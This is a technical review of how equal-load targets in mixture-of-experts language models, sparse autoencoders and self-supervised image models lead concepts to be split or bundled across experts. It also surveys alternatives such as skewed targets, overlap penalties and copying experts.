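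SAE results also don't show how the language model organises a concept. Eleven latents for San Francisco may reflect eleven distinctions that the model uses, or may just let the SAE describe the model's vectors more efficiently. As a further reason for caution, Shi and colleagues cite the finding that SAEs whose directions stay close to their random starting values score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests. In an MoE model, by contrast, the router chooses which weights process a token, so if it splits a concept across experts, different parts of the model handle that concept.

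## What happens when features or clusters are made to fire equally often?

The latents of the SAEs in the previous comparison could fire at whatever rates training produced. Other systems push their units towards equal use. One kind of SAE can give every latent the same quota of tokens, another divides its latents among load-balanced experts, and several methods for training image models favour clusters of equal size. Researchers have compared the results of each approach with those of an alternative.

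### Quotas for latents

A *TopK SAE* keeps the k strongest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. Every token then has k active latents, but one latent may be active on most tokens and another on none. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) introduces the *Feature Choice SAE*, which applies expert-choice routing to latents. Latent i is active on the mᵢ tokens in the batch where its score is highest, so a token can have many active latents or few.

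The designer has to choose the quotas mᵢ. Ayonrinde gives an argument for making them equal, which is that each activation then carries the most information about its token, provided that all latents are about equally informative. But existing SAEs don't use their latents equally. In a set of openly available SAEs, the latent of rank i was active with a frequency roughly proportional to

1/(i + β)^α

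with an exponent α of about 1.0 and an offset β of about 6.8. The curve fits well overall (R² = 0.982) and better still between ranks 100 and 20,000 (R² = 0.996), but the rarest latents are active less often than it implies.

The offset flattens the top of the curve, making the most common item 14 times as common as the hundredth instead of 100 times. If the 100,000 concepts in the Zipf example followed the offset curve, the most common would make up 1.35% of tokens, less than the 1.56% that each of 64 experts receives. The router wouldn't have to split any concept, and all 64 experts would have to bundle concepts.

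Ayonrinde trained SAEs on vectors from the sixth layer of GPT-2 small, in batches of 1,536 tokens, with an average of 0.8% of latents active per token. The table uses these settings for a dictionary of 6,144 latents, with quotas rounded down.

| Rank of latent | Tokens per batch, equal quotas | Tokens per batch, Zipf quotas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1,436 |
| 10 | 12 | 667 |
| 100 | 12 | 104 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 11 |
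| 6,144 | 12 | 1 |

Zipf quotas beat equal quotas by more than 10% on "loss recovered", which is based on the language model's prediction loss when the SAE's output replaces the original vectors. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one that does no better than replacing the vectors with zeros scores 0%.

The earlier examples suggest why equal quotas do badly. "Inside a quotation", at 8% of tokens, would occur about 123 times per batch, so covering it would take at least ten latents with quotas of 12. Closing brackets in LaTeX, at 0.01%, would occur about once every six or seven batches. A latent for them would still have to be active on 12 tokens per batch, so at most about 1% of its activations could be on brackets. Zipf quotas only reduce this problem, since even a quota of one token per batch is more than six times the frequency of the brackets.

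The result also shows the limits of the information argument. The on/off state of a latent that is active on a share q of tokens can carry at most q log₂(1/q) + (1 − q) log₂(1/(1 − q)) bits. Summed over the 6,144 latents, this is about 410 bits per token with equal quotas and 300 with Zipf quotas, so the SAE with Zipf quotas gave the better reconstruction despite its lower capacity. Su and Liu's argument for balanced experts is also about how much information the choice of unit could carry, which need not be how much the model can use.

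This is the most direct test of equal use, but the evidence is limited. Ayonrinde reports the comparison in a single sentence, without saying how wide the SAEs were or how much the result varied between runs. The usual procedure was to train an SAE without quotas, then impose them in a final fine-tuning stage. If the SAE with equal quotas was also trained this way, its latents already fired at unequal frequencies when the quotas were imposed, and equal quotas may have performed worse than if they had been used from the start.

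The effect is probably smaller for experts. A latent can only add a multiple of one direction, so forcing it to fire on an unsuitable token usually adds error. An expert is a network that can process unrelated tokens differently, so sending them to it to fill its quota should do less harm.

### Is the Zipf curve a property of text?

Later work has checked the shape of the curve, but nobody seems to have repeated the quota comparison. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measured latent frequencies in three TopK SAEs of different sizes on 100,000 new tokens. In the middle of the range, the exponents were between 1.00 and 1.20. The fit was looser than Ayonrinde's, with R² between 0.868 and 0.887, and the rarest latents again fell below the curve. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a set of artificial data for testing SAEs, uses Zipf-like frequencies by default, but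 it cites Ayonrinde as one reason, so it isn't independent support.

Some of the curve may come from the SAE rather than from concept frequencies. Ayonrinde also plotted how often the latents fired before training, when they had random directions and couldn't have stood for concepts. The frequencies already followed a Zipf curve down to about rank 3,000, compared with about rank 24,000 after training. Ayonrinde speculates that latents that happen to fire often at the start get more training and become useful on still more tokens. This resembles the loop that leads to router collapse.

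The curve also leaves out concepts that have no latent. In the simplest model from *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), an SAE without quotas covers concepts strictly from most to least frequent, so its latents may cover only a small part of the tail.

### Small SAEs behind a balanced router

An SAE scores every latent on every token, which takes a lot of computation when the dictionary is large. In *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024) reduced this computation by dividing the dictionary among experts. Each expert in a *Switch SAE* is a small TopK SAE, and a router sends each vector to only one of them. The training loss includes the balancing term from the Switch Transformer.

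Mudide and colleagues compared an ordinary TopK SAE with Switch SAEs, which divide their latents among experts. Each SAE had 24,576 latents and was trained on the eighth layer of GPT-2 small. The Switch SAEs had 16 to 128 experts, with between 1,536 and 192 latents in each. Latents counted as near-duplicates if their directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. The TopK SAE had none, but 5–10% of latents in the Switch SAEs had a near-duplicate, and the Switch SAEs' reconstruction was worse.

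Their explanation for the duplicates is that concepts don't fall into groups that never occur together. Suppose the router sends medical text to one expert and history to another. Both kinds of text contain quotations, and only one expert runs on each token, so both experts need a latent for quotations. This would happen even if the medical expert handled 90% of the text, so the duplicates alone aren't evidence that equal load causes splitting.

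Equal load could still cause some of the duplicate latents. Suppose 64 latents are active on an average token, their frequencies follow Ayonrinde's curve, and every expert that receives a concept's tokens has a latent for it. Under exactly equal load, a concept on 8% of tokens needs latents in at least two of 16 experts, or at least six of 64. Across the whole dictionary, such copies would make up at least 2% of latents with 16 experts, 10% with 64 and 23% with 128.

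Equal load alone could therefore explain duplicates on roughly the observed scale. The figure for 128 experts is well above anything Mudide and colleagues measured, so at least one assumption fails. The loads may not have been equal, or some experts may have omitted common concepts or represented them in directions too different to count as duplicates.

Mudide and colleagues found fewer duplicates when more latents were active per token, which counts against equal load as the main cause. Each latent is then active more often, so equal load should force more copies. It isn't obvious that their own explanation accounts for the decrease either.

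They also suspected that the duplicated latents were mostly frequent ones, as we would expect from the counting argument. Their evidence is indirect. They had a language model describe each latent and then judge from the description whether the latent would be active on new text. For Switch SAEs, the judge recognised more of the texts on which a latent was active but also gave more false positives. Mudide and colleagues took this to mean that the SAEs had extra copies of frequent latents, but they didn't compare the frequencies of duplicated and unique latents.

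Mudide and colleagues trained Switch SAEs with 16 and 32 experts at 11 balancing weights between 0.001 and 100. Reconstruction error changed little, and a weight of 3 gave the best results. Counting duplicate features and measuring expert loads in these already trained models would show whether stronger balancing produces more duplicates.

### More than one active expert

In *Beyond Redundancy*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) kept the same balancing loss but ran at least two experts on each token. In their *Scale SAE*, the latents of all the selected experts compete for the same k places. A second change, called feature scaling, amplifies differences between the encoder weights of latents within an expert. Xu and colleagues report 24% lower reconstruction error than earlier SAEs with experts and 99% less redundancy at the same threshold of 0.9.

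Redundancy was much lower in all the models with several active experts, even without feature scaling, probably because copies of a latent compete when their experts run together. When only one expert runs at a time, two copies in different experts are never active together, so duplication doesn't waste any of the k places on a token. When both experts run, the copies can take two of the k places to represent what one could.

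The balancing loss therefore can't be enough on its own to cause the duplicates. Activating two of 64 experts relaxes the equal-load constraint, but a concept on 8% of tokens would still need at least three experts, down from six. If equal load had been the main cause of the duplicates, halving the number of experts needed shouldn't have removed nearly all of them.

Xu and colleagues came closer to measuring splitting by recording which experts ran on 1,500 past-tense verbs. The verbs were spread widely over the experts when only one was active at a time. When several were active, a small group of experts processed most of the verbs, although the spread widened again with 16 active. So the amount of splitting can vary widely under the same balancing loss, depending on how many experts run at once.

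Different concepts were still bundled in the same expert. When Xu and colleagues examined the word "apples" in a sentence about fruit, the strongest latents in one expert responded to plural nouns, countable nouns, plants and fruit. Some duplication also remained, since another expert had two latents for Apple, the company. Xu and colleagues could not identify a single meaning for one of the eight strongest latents.

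Most large MoE language models run several experts per token, and in this respect resemble the Scale SAE more than the Switch SAE. But their experts produce whole vectors and have no shared limit on active latents, so there may be less pressure on experts not to duplicate each other. In *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers*, a study of redundancy in MoE models, Omi, Sen and Farhadi (2025) argue that pushing towards uniform loads makes routing inconsistent during training, so several experts use capacity to learn the same thing. Their alternative loss encourages similar tokens to choose the same experts. Compared with a popular balancing loss, it reduced redundancy and made training converge 36% faster.

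This supports the link between standard balancing and duplicated knowledge. But the new loss is also designed to balance load, so the comparison is more about the method of balancing than about equal load itself.

### Equal-sized clusters in image models

Many image models learn without labels by training to give similar vectors to two altered versions of the same picture, such as two different crops. A model could satisfy this goal by giving every picture the same vector, so the loss also has to spread the vectors out. *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning* (Assran, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) shows that several ways of spreading them out favour clusters of equal size.

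The preference is explicit in Masked Siamese Networks (MSN). This method compares each picture's vector with a set of learned vectors called *prototypes*, which act as cluster centres, and turns the similarities into probabilities. Its loss is

(1/N) Σₙ H(pₙ⁺, pₙ) − λH(p̄)

where pₙ and pₙ⁺ are the cluster probabilities for two versions of picture n, and p̄ is the average over the batch. The first term is small when the two versions are confidently assigned to the same cluster. The second rewards a high entropy of p̄, which is highest when the batch uses all prototypes equally. Apart from a constant, it is the same penalty that Candocia and colleagues applied to their experts.

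The SwAV method goes further and requires equal use of the prototypes within each batch. VICReg and SimCLR have no prototypes, but Assran and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, their losses amount to a form of k-means clustering. K-means doesn't require clusters to be equal in size, but it works best when they are similar and can split a large cluster when they aren't. Its bias toward equal sizes is therefore weaker than SwAV's.

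To test the consequences, they trained models on ImageNet, whose pictures fall into 1,000 roughly equal classes. In one condition, each batch contained pictures from 960 classes. In the other, each batch contained pictures from only eight classes for SimCLR and two for the other methods (an appendix gives different numbers for MSN). Every picture was equally likely to appear in both conditions, so only the mix within batches changed. The table shows how the narrow batches affected classification accuracy, in percentage points.

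| Method | Favours equal-sized clusters | ImageNet | iNaturalist 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | yes | −11.2 | −8.0 |
| MSN | yes | −17.7 | −15.1 |
| VICReg | yes | −17.7 | −17.3 |
| data2vec | no | −0.8 | +0.3 |
| MAE | no | −0.1 | +1.4 |

The counting argument explains the drop for MSN well. The model had 1,024 prototypes. If a batch contains two classes and its images must be spread equally over all the prototypes, each class has to cover about 512 of them, so the prototypes must depend on something other than class. When Assran and colleagues generated pictures from individual prototypes, those trained on broad batches often matched particular classes, while those trained on narrow batches matched shapes, poses or textures. Training on narrow batches therefore split each class across many prototypes that each mixed several classes.

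The classes were equally common overall, so this experiment is about the scope of balancing. In the closest counterpart in language models, Qiu and colleagues found that computing the balancing loss over a few sequences harms both prediction and specialisation. The effect was much smaller in their work, but limiting each batch to two classes is also a far more extreme restriction than using a few sequences of text.

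### Replacing the equal-use target

Assran and colleagues then replaced the entropy term in MSN with a penalty on the divergence between p̄ and any target distribution they chose. They trained the modified model, with one prototype per species, on iNaturalist 2018, which has about 430,000 pictures of 8,142 species, some photographed far more often than others. One target was a mild power law, in which prototype k's share is proportional to 1/k^0.25, so the most used prototype gets 9.5 times the share of the least used. Another was the true distribution of species. The table shows accuracy on three classification tests.

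| Training pictures | Target for prototype use | iNaturalist 2018 | CIFAR-100 | Places205 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist 2018 | Equal | 29.1% | 59.4% | 36.9% |
| iNaturalist 2018 | Power law | 30.1% | 60.1% | 37.7% |
| iNaturalist 2018 | True species frequencies | 32.1% | 60.3% | 38.3% |
| ImageNet | Equal | 41.9% | 81.7% | 54.0% |
| ImageNet | Power law | 22.0% | 63.8% | 38.3% |

On the uneven collection, the power law helped a little and the true frequencies helped more. On ImageNet, the same power law lowered performance by up to 19.9 points. An unequal target isn't better in itself, and a wrong one can hurt far more than a right one helps. Giving experts Zipf-like loads is therefore risky, because nobody knows the frequencies of a language model's concepts as Assran and colleagues knew those of the species.

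They also tried changing the data to suit the equal target by showing pictures of rare species more often. Accuracy on iNaturalist fell from 29.1% to 23.4%. They suggest the model saw too many repeats of the same few pictures.

In a smaller experiment, an equal-use target changed which concepts a model learned. Assran and colleagues took greyscale pictures from ten equally common classes and added a handwritten digit to the corner of each. The digits followed a power law with an exponent of 0.5, so the most common appeared on about 20% of pictures and the rarest on 6%. The model gave similar vectors to pictures with the same digit when the target for its ten prototypes followed the same power law, but it ignored the digits when the target was equal use.

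The test shows that a threefold range of frequencies can be enough to remove a concept from the vectors when the penalty is very strong. The weight λ on the target was 100, compared with 1 in the earlier ImageNet runs and 5 on iNaturalist. The evidence is limited to examples of neighbouring pictures.

### Later work on prototypes

*DOS* (Abdelsamad, Ulrich and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to three-dimensional scans of streets and rooms. The method alternately rescales the rows and columns of a table of similarities between points and 1,024 prototypes, so that the prototypes' totals follow a Zipf distribution instead of being equal, as they are in the standard procedure. This change adds almost no computation.

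Their pictures show unusually clear splitting. With equal totals, the model divided large, common surfaces such as roads among several prototypes, partly according to distance from the vehicle. With Zipf totals, a road activated its prototypes more consistently. The split prototypes have some meaning, since a person could name "distant road" as a concept, but they describe the scanner's position more than the street's contents. The method also beat earlier ones on several benchmarks, but it includes two other changes, so those scores don't measure the benefit of unequal use.

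Near-duplicate prototypes can also have a different cause. In *Why Prototypes Collapse*, Arteaga, Aasan and colleagues (2025) counted the distinct prototypes in released image models, treating any two within about 13 degrees of each other as the same. DINO had 908 distinct prototypes out of 60,000, iBOT had 3,057 out of 8,192, and CAPI had 16,383 out of 16,384.

Arteaga and colleagues attribute the duplicates to training the prototypes and the rest of the model on the same loss. Early in training, prototypes can lower that loss by moving closer together, without the model learning anything more about the pictures. When they fitted the prototypes separately, as the centres of a statistical mixture, the duplicates disappeared. The mixture lets some centres receive more pictures than others, so the change may also have relaxed equal use. Still, routers and experts also learn from a shared loss,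 so duplicate experts in a language model wouldn't be enough to show that load balancing was the cause.

The image results apply least well to language models when they concern what a model learns. In MSN and SwAV, the cluster assignments are the training signal, so nothing else in training may lead the model to represent a concept that doesn't fit equal clusters. A language model learns mainly by predicting the next token, so it has to keep track of quotations if that improves its predictions, however unequal their frequency. MAE, which learns by reconstructing missing parts of a picture, is closer to a language model in this respect, and narrow batches hardly affected it. In a language model, an equal-load target is more likely to change which experts process a concept than whether the model represents it.

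## How can experts be allowed unequal loads, and what does it cost?

A layer can give both common and rare concepts their own experts only if some experts process far more tokens than others. Most alternatives to the standard design change the number, size or internal structure of the experts but still use a balancing loss to even out how often the router picks them. A few let loads differ, and these need another way to keep processors busy and experts well trained.

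### Many very small experts

In *MONET*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 262,144 experts in every layer, hoping that each expert would handle a single concept. Storing that many separate networks would take too much memory, so each layer stores two sets of 512 half-experts. Any half from one set can combine with any half from the other, which gives 512 × 512 experts.

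The table applies the Zipf example with 100,000 concepts to three cases. In the first two, each token goes to one expert. In the third, each token uses one half from each set, and only the halves have equal loads.

| Units with equal loads | Concepts the router must split | Fewest experts for the most common concept | Least bundling | Least splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 experts | 5 | 6 | 5.8 bits | 0.3 bits |
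| 262,144 experts | 21,682 | 21,683 | 0.1 bits | 6.6 bits |
| Two sets of 512 halves | 42 | 43 | about 0 | 1.1 bits |

With an equal target on every expert, adding experts again reduces bundling but increases splitting. Monet is closer to the last row, because its balancing loss acts on the two halves that make up each expert. A rare concept can have a combination to itself as long as other combinations supply the rest of the load on each of its halves. One expert's load could then be more than 2,000 times another's. The drawback is that experts aren't independent, because 512 of them share each half.

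The halves ended up with nearly equal use. The balancing loss has a minimum of 6.238 (the natural logarithm of 512), and it reached 6.280 at the weight Park and colleagues chose. Without balancing it was 6.433, so use was not very uneven then either. Average benchmark accuracy was 51.0% with balancing and 50.5% without, but they also changed the weight of a second loss, which rewards confident routing, at the same time.

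Park and colleagues counted an expert as specialised in one of 14 subjects if the router's probability for that subject was at least twice that for any other. About 32% of the experts in a 1.4-billion-parameter model met this threshold, compared with none in OLMoE. History had 118,407 experts and the category "other" had 11,045. Common subjects would get more experts if frequency drove splitting, but history may have more because it contains more distinct concepts. Park and colleagues didn't compare these counts with each subject's share of the training text.

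In a version trained on code, deleting the experts for one programming language lowered the score in that language by 9 to 31 percentage points and scores in the other languages by less than two points on average. Much of the model's ability in a language therefore depends on a group of experts, although this doesn't show that any single expert is monosemantic.

Monet did less well when Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*. They trained models on records of chess games and checked how well single neurons detected properties of the board. (This is not the Yang who wrote *Latent Prototype Routing*.) Monet's two versions scored 0.312 and 0.283, below a dense model (0.356) and a Switch Transformer with eight experts (0.424). Yang, Venhoff and colleagues suspect that combining halves stops experts from working independently. The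 test scored neurons, not whole experts, so it only partly addresses Monet's aim.

Monet also gives up the usual saving in computation. Its 1.4-billion-parameter model needed about 8% more computation than a dense model of similar size. The better of its two versions averaged 47.8% on eight benchmarks, compared with 48.4% for the dense model.

### Experts that run on every token

A shared expert has the highest possible load because it processes every token, whatever the router chooses. *DeepSeekMoE* used shared experts to reduce the redundancy of several experts learning the same common knowledge. *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) explains that a shared expert can supply that knowledge, so the other experts don't need to learn it.

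A shared expert addresses duplicated knowledge, but the counting argument still holds. Tokens inside quotations still need a routed expert as well as the shared one. If they make up 8% of the text, they must still spread over at least six of 64 equally loaded experts, so the router's log looks as split as before. But those experts may no longer need to store knowledge about quotations, and the router can divide the tokens among them by some rarer property. Rare concepts still have to share routed experts, and the shared expert is likely to be as polysemantic as a dense layer.

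The evidence is mixed on whether shared experts, which are always active, improve prediction. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (2025) trained expert layers to imitate one layer of a small dense model, dividing a fixed total of 256 neurons between shared and routed experts. The expert layers left 2.97% of the variance unexplained with no shared neurons and 2.28% when half were shared. *Slicing and Dicing*, a study of over 2,000 training runs, found that language models with shared experts performed the same as or slightly worse than those without, at the same computation per token. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) offers a possible reason for such differences. In its analysis, a shared expert helps when its way of learning suits the common structure better than the routed experts' way does.

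Shared experts also make the router's log less useful, because knowing which routed experts ran reveals less about what the layer did. *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) removed experts from three trained models, and removing a shared expert raised perplexity much more than removing a routed one. The paper also compared models trained with and without shared experts. In those with shared experts, changing which routed experts ran changed the layer's output less, because the shared experts dominated it.

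Some models develop a shared expert without being designed to. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) decomposes dense layers into many experts. Its trained layers sent every token through the same expert, while the rest specialised in various themes and linguistic patterns. A router may therefore separate common material from rare material by itself if it is free to do so.

### Experts of unequal size

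Giving experts different sizes doesn't necessarily give them different loads. *Mixture of Diverse Size Experts* (2024) keeps the standard balancing loss, so the router picks large and small experts equally often. The design puts a large and a small expert on the same processor to even out the work. The counting argument still applies to this design.

*HMoE* (2024) comes closer to setting an unequal target. Its router sent more tokens to the larger experts despite the standard load-balancing loss, so the paper makes the penalty depend on expert size. If the penalty for expert i is proportional to its size sᵢ, and the router gives each token's chosen expert a probability of 1, the total penalty is proportional to Σ sᵢfᵢ². This is lowest when the load fᵢ is inversely proportional to sᵢ, so an expert four times as wide as another would get a quarter as many tokens.

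Such a target evens out computation without accounting for how often each concept occurs. It would suit a text in which common concepts need little processing and rare ones need a lot. Commas and specialised mathematics might fit that pattern, but verbs don't, because they are common and not simple to process.

*Slicing and Dicing* found no benefit for prediction from mixing expert sizes. Its mixed layers had experts of two sizes, one twice the other, and performed about as well as we would expect from the nearest single-size layers. A factor of two is tiny compared with the range of concept frequencies, and the study didn't examine what individual experts responded to.

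### Routing by internal sparsity

Yang and colleagues designed MoE-X to make individual neurons monosemantic, rather than whole experts. It uses the ReLU activation function, which sets negative values to zero, so most neurons in an expert are inactive on any given token. Its router favours the experts that will activate the fewest neurons.

Running every expert to count its active neurons would lose the compute savings of an MoE, so the router estimates the number. It uses the average and spread of an expert's weights to compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the inputs that the token would give the expert's neurons. If those inputs follow a normal distribution, the share of active neurons is Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The router picks the experts with the smallest share.

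The chess test gives one score for how well single neurons detect properties of the board and another for how well the board can be reconstructed from the neurons.

| Layer | Detecting properties | Reconstructing the board |
|---|---|---|
| Standard experts and router | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| Sparsity router only | 0.404 | 0.740 |
| ReLU experts only | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| Both (MoE-X) | 0.428 | 0.840 |

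Nearly all the improvement came from the ReLU experts. The loss in prediction quality was small and inconsistent. On one collection of web text, the smaller MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.42, compared with 18.36 for a Switch Transformer, while the larger one did better than its counterpart (14.78 against 15.43).

MoE-X still has a balancing loss and activates two of eight experts for each token, so each expert receives about a quarter of all tokens. With shares that large, few concepts are common enough to need splitting across experts, but every expert has to handle a great many concepts. Sparse neurons may make the concepts within an expert easier to separate.

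### A skewed target

A more direct solution is to give each expert its own target. Let qᵢ be the share of assignments intended for expert i, with all the qᵢ adding up to 1. The balancing loss then becomes

α · Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ / qᵢ

which is the standard loss when every qᵢ is 1/E. Its slope with respect to Pᵢ is α · fᵢ/qᵢ, so the penalty on an expert depends on its load relative to its own target. The bias rule needs a similar change: it would lower an expert's bias when the load exceeded qᵢ instead of the average.

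In the earlier example with eight concepts and eight experts, matching them one to one added 0.65α to the standard loss. With the concept frequencies as targets, the same matching adds nothing. The developer can assign these targets to the experts in any order, because the experts are interchangeable before training.

The load targets don't need to be extreme. In the Zipf example with 64 experts, equal load allows at most ten monosemantic experts. Suppose instead that the 56 most common concepts each get their own expert and the other eight experts share the remaining concepts equally. No concept is split, and the busiest expert has 5.3 times the average load, compared with 39 times for the router without a load target. However, the eight mixed experts process 62% of the tokens, and the choice of expert gives 4.6 bits of information about the concept, compared with up to 5.7 under equal load.

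But nobody knows the frequencies of a language model's concepts in advance, and a wrong target creates the same kind of conflict as an equal one. If the eight concepts were equally common, the Zipf target would add 0.53α to the loss of a one-to-one match. A skewed target also protects less well against collapse. When every token goes to one expert, the balancing loss is 8α under the equal target but only 2.7α under the Zipf target, if that expert is the one with the largest target load.

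Nobody seems to have published a language model trained with a Zipf-like load target. The closest experiments used Zipf quotas for SAE latents and power-law targets for image clusters.

### Penalizing overlap instead of unequal load

Training itself could also determine the loads. *Function Over Form* (He, Liu et al., 2026) calls load imbalance "an inherent byproduct of specialization" and replaces the balancing loss with a penalty on experts that receive the same tokens. For every pair of experts, the training program counts the tokens that went to exactly one of the two. These counts always add up to the same total, so minimising the sum of their squares pushes all pairs towards the same count. Idle experts make the counts uneven, so the penalty also discourages collapse.

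The penalty still pushes somewhat towards equal loads. With one active expert per token, no two experts share a token, so the count for a pair is the sum of their loads. Those sums can all be the same only if every load is equal. With eight active experts per token, as in the models that He and colleagues trained, busy experts can offset their extra load by sharing more tokens with each other.

Both models had 128 experts per layer. The table compares the penalty with a balancing loss computed over the global batch and with the bias rule.

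| Total parameters | Global balancing loss | Bias rule | Overlap penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8B | 8.460 | 8.462 | 8.443 |
| 30B | 6.099 | 6.114 | 6.086 |

These differences in perplexity are small. The penalty's log perplexity is about 0.002 lower than the better alternative's, a tenth of the difference that Clark and colleagues treated as insignificant in their own models. The penalty also gave the best scores on all six benchmarks at both sizes. In a smaller model, the penalty did worse than the bias rule with 32 experts and better with 64 or 128.

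Similarity between experts' outputs is more relevant to splitting. He et al. measured it by giving different experts the same inputs. In the early layers, experts trained with the bias rule had the most similar outputs, and their loads were also the most even. This is what we would expect if strict balance makes several experts learn the same thing. But the methods also differ in other ways, and nobody checked whether the similar experts handled common concepts.

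### Copying busy experts

Unequal loads leave some processors waiting for others. He and colleagues solved this by copying experts during training:

1. Each processor reserves room for one or two extra experts.
2. Before each global batch, the training program copies busy experts to processors with little work.
3. Within the batch, it sends tokens to whichever copy has the shortest queue.
4. After the batch, it adds up the gradients from all copies of an expert, updates the original, and overwrites the copies with the new weights.

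With one extra expert per processor, the work was spread more evenly across processors than under the bias rule without copies. With two, it was spread almost perfectly evenly. Training ran slightly slower than with the bias rule because copying weights takes time.

Copying an expert spreads a concept's tokens over several places without splitting the concept in the sense that matters for interpretation, because all the copies have the same weights and compute the same function. The log can list them under one expert number, a researcher needs only one label, and an edit to the original carries over to every copy. But when equal load splits a concept during training, the experts start from different weights and see different tokens, so the researcher has to discover that they belong together and work out whether their differences mean anything.

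Developers also copy experts when running a model for users. *CRAFT* measured expert loads in DeepSeek-R1 while the model processed German PDF files. In one layer, the busiest expert had over 27 times the average load, so it handled about 84% of all tokens. Moving whole experts between processors can't balance a load like that.

The main drawback of copying experts is the memory it takes. A widely used tool puts at least one extra copy of an expert per layer on every processor. On a cluster of six machines running Kimi K2, this left 75% less memory for the text being processed, and throughput was 46% lower than with no copies. *CRAFT* gives most of the copies to the layers with the most uneven loads, since copies beyond about the first 16 in a layer hardly helped. On larger clusters, it used about a seventh as many copies as the tool, and its throughput was 14% higher on average.

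Copying experts could also handle loads as skewed as Zipf's law predicts. *Fine-grained MoE Load Balancing with Linear Programming* (2025) simulated 32 experts, with the r-th busiest expert's load proportional to 1/rˢ. When s was below 1, giving every expert the same number of copies was enough to equalise the work across processors. More skewed loads required extra copies of the busier experts, which made the work perfectly even in every case tested.

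Copying experts in a finished model can't undo any splitting or bundling that happened in training. Copying helps with these problems only if developers plan for it before training and relax the equal-load target, as He and colleagues did.

### What equal loads protect against

Copying experts keeps hardware from sitting idle, but it uses memory and some communication. Very uneven loads can also stop a training run. Shazeer and colleagues had to start training with nearly equal loads, because otherwise a processor could run out of memory before the balancing loss took effect. Copies can relieve this too, but only if the program places them before the overload occurs.

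Copying experts doesn't prevent collapse. If the router sent everything to one expert, the system would make more copies of it, so some pressure to use all experts is still needed. In *Slicing and Dicing*, the weakest balancing, a loss weight of 0.0001 with no bias rule, gave the worst results. None of the stronger settings was clearly best with up to 128 experts. Candocia and colleagues found that strong penalties changed the success rate, but the mildest one they reported did not. A weak target may be enough to prevent collapse while still allowing uneven loads.

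Experts for rare concepts might also get too little training data. In a training run of 67 billion tokens, an expert that handled only closing brackets in LaTeX, at 0.01% of the text, would train on 6.7 million tokens, compared with about a billion for each of 64 equally loaded experts. Copying an expert can't help, because the copies would split the same tokens.

*Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* tries to improve weak experts without changing the router's choices:

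1. For each token, the training program multiplies the prediction loss by an active expert's router weight and by the size of that expert's output.
2. It adds up these products for each expert and divides by the number of tokens in the batch.
3. It keeps a running average of this score and gives experts with higher scores more weight in the training loss.

In a model with 746 million parameters, the loss of the worst expert fell by 2% and the spread between experts by more than 8%, while the mean barely changed. Forcing tokens to use experts that the router had ranked in the middle raised loss from about 3.2 to 7.1 with the new method and to 7.2 with standard training. In a model with 10.3 billion parameters, average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 66.3% to 67.7%.

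These results don't show that the method would help rarely used experts. Step 2 divides by the number of tokens in the batch, not the number the expert received. An expert with a hundredth of another's tokens and the same loss per token therefore gets a hundredth of its score, so very unequal loads would shift the extra weight to the busy experts. The weights also differ very little. At the setting that worked best in the smaller model, two scores would have to differ by about 100 for the weights to differ by 10%, but the loss on a typical token is about 3. The improvement may instead come from the formula giving more weight to tokens that produce large expert outputs.

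The method worked best with the balancing loss left on. In the smaller model, it averaged 55.2% accuracy with the loss and 54.5% without it, compared with 54.0% for standard training. The paper therefore presents the method as an addition to balancing.

The same experiments show little sign that light use makes an expert worse. Under standard training, the least-used group of experts had a loss of 3.07, compared with 3.18 for the busiest group. But the least-used experts may have received easier tokens, and the balancing loss limited how rarely the router could use them. The experiments have not yet included training mixes with very rare domains, where a shortage of data would be most likely to matter.
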